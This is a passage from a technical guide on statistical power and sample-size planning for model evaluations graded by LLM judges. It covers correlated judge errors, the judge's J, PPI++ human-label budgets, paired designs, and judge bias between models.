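Zhang and Martinez asked each of seven open-weight models to judge the same items repeatedly, collecting 52,500 verdicts in total, with ten verdicts per item under three prompts and on two sets of VerifyBench items. On the set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate, 2 − Se − Sp, in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and set, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false-pass rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

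Adding a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts improved the model considerably. On the balanced set, its intervals for the false-pass rate contained the human-label value in 90% of cases. But the improved model still depends on a good judge. Its estimate of the share of correct answers was off by 2.7 points on average when J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. An evaluator needs some human labels to find out how high J is.

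Different judges can share mistakes too. When Ameur and colleagues made the mistakes of three simulated judges increasingly dependent, the average error of the estimate without human labels rose from 0.85 to 3.4 percentage points. Human labels on a random 10% of items kept the error between 0.6 and 1.0 points. They also report dependence of 0.41 to 0.70 among real web-agent judges, two of which used the same underlying model, compared with a maximum of 0.23 in the simulation. These figures may not be on the same scale, but they suggest that the simulated judges were not unusually dependent.

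An evaluator can report a range that allows for some dependence between the judges. In one simulated case, the three-judge method estimated a rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the full dependence in the simulation gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%, and allowing for half of it gave 45.7% to 54.7%. Both ranges contain the true rate, but choosing how much dependence to allow for requires evidence beyond the judges' verdicts, such as human labels.

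Ameur and colleagues see a panel of judges only as a check on a random human audit. But their simulated audit had perfect labels. If labellers mislabelled 5% of the good items and 5% of the bad ones, the audit's estimate of the share of good items would shift by only 0.25 percentage points when 52.5% of items are good, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. When 5% are good, the shift would be 4.5 points, more than the largest average error of the three-judge method in the simulation.

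## How the judge's error rates enter a power calculation

Before comparing two models, an evaluator has to decide how many outputs to grade. That number depends on the judge's J, so misestimating J makes the study too small or larger than necessary.

The calculation starts with a chosen significance level and power. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring a difference when the models are equally good, and most studies set it at 5%. *Power* is the chance of detecting a difference of a stated size if it exists, and a common target is 80%. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size can detect with that power.

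### Comparing two judged rates

Suppose humans would pass 50% of one model's outputs and 60% of another's, and each model works on its own random sample of n tasks. The usual test divides the observed difference in pass rates by its standard error, and declares a difference if the ratio is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Chance moves the ratio around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. For it to exceed 1.96 in 80% of studies, its expected value must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting the difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

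n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. With perfect labels, p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and n is 385 per model.

With a judge that errs equally on both models, the difference in judged rates is J times the true difference, so the denominator becomes J²(θ₁ − θ₂)². The numerator hardly changes while both rates stay near one half. The number of items therefore grows roughly as 1/J²:

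| Source of the error rates | J | Judged rates | Items per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 1 | 50.0% and 60.0% | 385 |
| Easy anchors | 0.90 | 50.0% and 59.0% | 477 |
| Representative anchors | 0.60 | 47.5% and 53.5% | 1,087 |

An evaluator who measured the hypothetical judge on easy anchors would plan for 477 items per model. The judge's actual J on the evaluation set is 0.60, so the study would have only 46% power to detect a true difference of ten points. If the study missed that difference, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the two models are equally good.

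With 1,000 items per model, the smallest detectable difference is about 6.3 points with perfect labels and 10.4 points with the judge's labels. The number of items needed rises quickly as the difference shrinks. Distinguishing true rates of 50% and 55% with the judge would take about 4,350 items per model.

The 1/J² rule underestimates the required sample size when the true rates are far from one half. Separating models with true rates of 80% and 90% would take 197 items per model with perfect labels and 937 with the judge. That is almost five times as many, while the rule predicts only 2.8 times. Perfect labels vary less when nearly all outputs pass, but the judge's errors keep its verdicts noisy. Putting the expected judged rates into the full formula is therefore safer.

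Correcting the scores with one shared J doesn't increase power, because it divides both the difference and its standard error by J and so leaves their ratio unchanged. The correction makes the estimated difference the right size on average, but it adds no evidence that a difference exists beyond what the judged rates already provide.

### Carrying the uncertainty in J into the plan

The 200 anchors in the earlier worked example gave a J of 0.61, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.72. The study needs about 750 items per model if J is 0.72 and about 1,570 if J is 0.50, so the pilot determines the required sample size only to within about a factor of two.

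A study of 1,087 items per model would have 92% power if J were 0.72 and 65% if it were 0.50. Planning with the lower end of the interval protects against low power but requires nearly 500 more items per model. A compromise is to use a value that the true J has only about a one-in-five chance of falling below. Here that value is 0.61 − 0.84 × 0.056, or about 0.56, which requires roughly 1,230 items per model. Judge verdicts are usually cheap, so researchers can often afford the larger sample that the lower end requires.

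### Pairing the models on the same tasks

Most benchmarks give every model the same tasks. A hard task then tends to lower both models' scores, and much of that variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared tasks as

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))] / (p₁ − p₂)²

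where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same task. In 40 comparisons from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on several benchmarks, the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the unpaired formula.

Those comparisons used scores for accuracy on benchmark questions, and a noisy judge reduces the benefit of pairing. Suppose the human labels for the two models in the running example have a correlation of 0.5. With perfect labels, pairing halves the requirement, from 385 items per model to 193 shared tasks. If the judge's errors on the two outputs are independent given the human labels, the covariance between its verdicts is only J², or 36%, of the covariance between the labels. Pairing then lowers the requirement by only 18%, from 1,087 items per model to 894 shared tasks. The saving is larger if the judge tends to make the same mistake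 on both outputs, for example because it misreads the task. The pilot should therefore measure ρ from the judge's own verdicts rather than from human labels or an earlier benchmark.

Kotawala also warns against multiplying the result of a formula that includes only one model's variance by 1 − ρ, which halves the sample size because it leaves out the other model's variance. For true rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation ρ of 0.30, this mistake gives 515 tasks instead of 1,028. An unpaired calculator that includes both variances should give about 1,471 tasks per model for the same rates.

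A difference can be statistically significant even when the benchmark is too small to detect it reliably. On HellaSwag, two models differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions, and the usual test gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the 5% limit. Kotawala calculates that the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

Related items further increase the number of outputs needed. If each task supplies five outputs and results within a task have a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises by the earlier factor of 2.2, from 1,087 to about 2,390. Kotawala found a similar effect on MMLU-Pro. Of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten, four were too close to distinguish with 80% power using the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Six pairs were too close when the analysis treated questions from the same subject as related.

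### Planning the number of human labels

Comparing two models' judged rates is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on both. An evaluator who is unwilling to assume this can use PPI++, which combines human labels on a random sample with judge verdicts on every item. The evaluator then plans around the limited supply of human labels, using r², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels.

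Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the required number of labels from sensitivity, specificity and the true rate. They also give a rule of thumb for when judged items are plentiful: the judge reduces the number of labels by a share r². Near a true rate of 50%, the invented judge has an r² of about 0.36, so the running example needs 385 × 0.64, or about 246, labels per model. Easy anchors would suggest an r² of 0.81 and only 73 labels. (The full formula gives 248 and 74.)

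With 73 labels per model, the real power would be 33%. An inflated J makes the planned number of labels too small by a factor of 3.4, whereas in a comparison of judged rates it makes the planned number of judged items too small by a factor of 2.3. The PPI++ estimate would still be unbiased, and readers could see from its wide interval that the study was too small.

The judge saves fewer labels when nearly all outputs pass. At a true pass rate of 90%, the same sensitivity and specificity give an r² of 0.16. A pilot on a mediocre model can therefore overstate the savings in a study of two very good ones, even if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

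Correcting each model's score separately with the Rogan-Gladen formula would again be worse than using no judge, because it would take about 700 random labels per model even with unlimited judged items.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to adapt any standard power calculation. The evaluator first works out n\*, the number of human labels that the study would need without a judge. If the judge grades N items per model, people must label enough of them, n, for the effective sample size described earlier to reach n\*:

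n\* = n / [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

As N grows, n falls towards a floor of n\*(1 − r²). In the running example, the floor is 246, and n is 341 with 500 judged items per model, 286 with 1,000 and 265 with 2,000. In one of Kim's examples, n\* is 200 and r² is 0.70, so the floor is 60, and people need to label 65 items when there are 2,000 judged items.

Judging more items does little to reduce the number of human labels needed if the judge is poor. For an n\* of 100, doubling the judged items from 200 to 400 reduces that number from 33 to 25 when r² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when r² is 0.1.

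Kim also considers labelling more items where the judge is less reliable. With 500 items on which r² is 0.8 and another 500 on which it is 0.3, the best plan for an n\* of 200 takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 labels instead of 94. A poor division, such as 150 labels from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195 labels to reach the same precision. An evaluator who is unsure where the judge is weak therefore loses little by sampling evenly.

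*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces a Python package called evalstats, uses the same formula and tests it in simulations. At an r² of 0.4, adding the judge was equivalent to having 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and at least 1.36 times as many. The paper recommends dropping the judge when r² is below 0.2, because the worst-case gain at that level was only 6%. Kim argues that even a modest r² reduces the number of labels needed. Both can be right, because Kim's formula leaves out the cost of running the judge and the difficulty of estimating the judge's best weight from few labels.

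The paper also recommends at least 30 random labels per model for trustworthy intervals, but that number does not guarantee useful power. In the running example, the smallest detectable difference with 30 labels per model would be about 29 points.

Pairing also changes the r² used to plan a PPI++ study. When people label both models' outputs on the same randomly chosen tasks, r² is the squared correlation between the *difference* in verdicts and the *difference* in labels. Chen and colleagues note that this can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either model alone. Under the earlier assumptions for paired tasks, it is about 0.22. The study then needs 151 tasks, or 302 labels, compared with about 500 labels for the unpaired design. Most of that saving comes from pairing, since a paired study with human labels alone would need 193 tasks, or 386 labels.

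### Testing one model against a limit

Some evaluations ask whether a single model's failure rate is below a limit, for example before release. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small labelled set and a large judged one. It works as follows:

1. Estimate from the labelled set how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags acceptable outputs.
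2. Use these two rates to convert the limit into a flagged rate, which is what the judge would report for a model exactly at the limit.
3. Lower that figure by 1.645 standard errors, counting the uncertainty in both error rates as well as in the flagged rate.
4. Certify the model only if the judge flags a smaller share than this.

The third step is meant to keep the chance of certifying a model that fails the standard at about 5%. Without it, the test would treat the estimated error rates as exact and certify such models too often.

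Having to estimate the judge's error rates reduces the test's power. Suppose the limit is a 25% failure rate, the model's true failure rate is 15%, and the evaluator has 100 labels and 10,000 verdicts from the invented judge. The judge would flag 37.5% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit, but the allowance for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 30.6%. The judge will flag about 31.5% of outputs from the model being tested, so the test certifies that model only 41% of the time. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 36.7% and the test would almost always certify the model. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap.

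Using only the 100 human labels, the evaluator would certify the same model about 79% of the time. Feng and colleagues show that for their test to beat human labels alone, J² must exceed a threshold calculated from the limit, the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates. In this example J² is 0.36, below the threshold of 1.38. With the error rates from easy anchors, J² would be 0.81 and the threshold 0.40, so the evaluator would wrongly expect the judge to help.

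Feng and colleagues found that versions of PPI usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges. They argue that their method is still useful because it shows how the judge errs, but an evaluator can get the same information from the confusion matrix and use PPI for the decision.

The test's error control also depends on the labelled items coming from the same population as the judged items. Suppose the evaluator labelled only hard items, on which the hypothetical judge flags 40% of acceptable outputs. A model that fails 35% of the time should not pass a limit of 25%, but with 100 hard labelled items the test would certify it about 20% of the time. With 1,000, the test would certify it 79% of the time, because the allowance for uncertainty shrinks while the estimated error rates remain wrong for the judged items.

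### Differences that more items can't fix

If the judge errs differently on two equally good models, their judged rates differ. Suppose both have a true rate of 50%, but the judge's sensitivity is 0.775 on one and 0.725 on the other. Their judged rates are 47.5% and 45%. The chance of a statistically significant difference, which should be 5%, then rises with the size of the study:

| Items per model | Chance of declaring a false difference |
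|---|---|
| 477 | 12% |
| 1,087 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses the same problem for companies that test a change to a product, such as a new prompt, before releasing it. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity on the changed version differ from those on the old one by ΔSe and ΔSp, the difference in judged rates is

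J(θ₁ − θ₀) + ΔSe·θ₁ − ΔSp(1 − θ₁)

where θ₁ and θ₀ are the true rates of the new and old versions, and J is measured on the old one. In Schultzberg's example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version. The change raises the true rate by two points, to 65%, but the judge is three points less sensitive to the new outputs. The real gain contributes 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points and the lost sensitivity takes away 0.03 × 65 = 1.95, so the judge reports a decline of 0.25 points.

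The last two terms add up to at most the larger of the two changes in error rate. If an evaluator knows that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 3 points between two models, the judged difference is wrong by at most 3 points, or 5 points of true difference when J is 0.60. A smaller apparent lead could come entirely from differences in the judge's error rates, however many items the study has.

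High agreement with human labels doesn't remove this risk. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports simulations of pass-or-fail verdicts from a biased judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Tests on the judge's uncorrected verdicts still found false differences about 37% of the time.

The same bias can hide a real improvement. In a constructed example from that paper, a new prompt makes a model's feedback better and shorter, but the judge prefers longer text. On 60 tasks, the judge's scores put the new version 0.08 points behind on a 25-point scale, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Adding human labels for 15 randomly chosen tasks and applying PPI puts the new version 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction works because people labelled outputs from both versions.

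Adding judges can remove some of this bias, but only the part on which the judges differ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured how much particular judges favour particular models. Nine judges scored up to 42 main systems (models with different prompts) from 0 to 5 on items from three public benchmarks and one new set. Anand then divided the variation in scores into parts due to systems, items, judges and their combinations.

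One part is the system-by-judge variance, which is large if one judge is generous to a system and another is harsh to it. More items average out the luck of which tasks a system got, but they leave this part untouched, because the judge brings the same preference to every item. With a single judge, the reliability of the scores therefore can't exceed

system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

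where a reliability of 1 means that the scores reflect only differences between systems. On items from the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.80 for the six current judges and 0.60 for all nine, which included a deliberately weak one. The ceiling for the current judges was just below the conventional target of 0.8, so a single one of them couldn't reach the target with any number of items. Five judges could reach it with 30 items.

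Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. After conversion to a five-point scale, all of them were smaller than about 0.54 points, the minimum difference that one judge could detect with the benchmark's 80 items. That estimate comes from the nine-judge data and a general scoring rubric. It is lenient in one respect, because Anand's formula uses 1.96 standard errors instead of 2.80, so a true difference of exactly that size would be detected only half the time.

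The ceiling depends heavily on how the judge grades. It rose to 0.99 when Anand showed judges pairs of answers in both orders and asked which was better, although this test covered only 11 systems. Choosing between answers also introduced a bias, as systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. Evaluators can largely cancel this bias by using both orders.

Anand's reliability figures don't use human labels, so they don't detect preferences that all the judges share, a limitation they have in common with the latent-class models described earlier. Human labels on each model's outputs can reveal both shared and individual preferences.

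### A planning procedure

The evaluator should first choose the smallest true difference that would change a decision. This choice must not be based on the difference observed in the pilot, which is mostly noise at the pilot's sample size. The rest of the plan has four steps.

1. Label a random pilot sample of both models' outputs, on the same tasks if the study is paired. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot can overstate r², which leaves the study with too few labels. Labels from a random pilot can also count towards the final study, except on outputs that helped to tune the judge's prompt.

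2. Choose a cautious J, such as the lower end of its interval. For PPI++, calculate r² from that J and the expected true rates, because r² from a pilot with a different pass rate may not apply.

3. Calculate the requirements for a range of plausible values. The table below does this for a first model with a true rate of 50% and a second that is 10 or 5 points better. The models work on separate tasks, and the label counts assume plentiful judged items. All figures are per model and rounded to the nearest ten.

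| J | Judged items, 10 points | Judged items, 5 points | Human labels with PPI++, 10 points | Human labels with PPI++, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,570 | 6,270 | 290 | 1,170 |
| 0.60 | 1,090 | 4,350 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 0.72 | 750 | 3,020 | 190 | 760 |
| 0.90 (easy anchors) | 480 | 1,930 | 70 | 300 |

4. Check J, sensitivity and specificity separately for each model before relying on judged rates alone, because differences between models can reverse a comparison, as in Fiedler's biology example.

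The check in step 4 can still miss a harmful difference, as it did in some of Fiedler's other comparisons. With 200 pilot anchors for each model, half of them labeled as passes, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sensitivities is about ±12 points. At a true rate of 50% and a J of 0.60, a 12-point difference in sensitivity would bias the comparison by nearly 10 points, as much as the difference the study is meant to detect.

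By that stage the evaluator already has 200 random labels per model. According to the table, to detect a 10-point difference PPI++ needs only about 50 more per model if J is 0.60, or 90 more if J is 0.50. PPI++ also remains valid if the judge treats the two models differently, so for a comparison like this one it is better to add these labels than thousands of extra verdicts.
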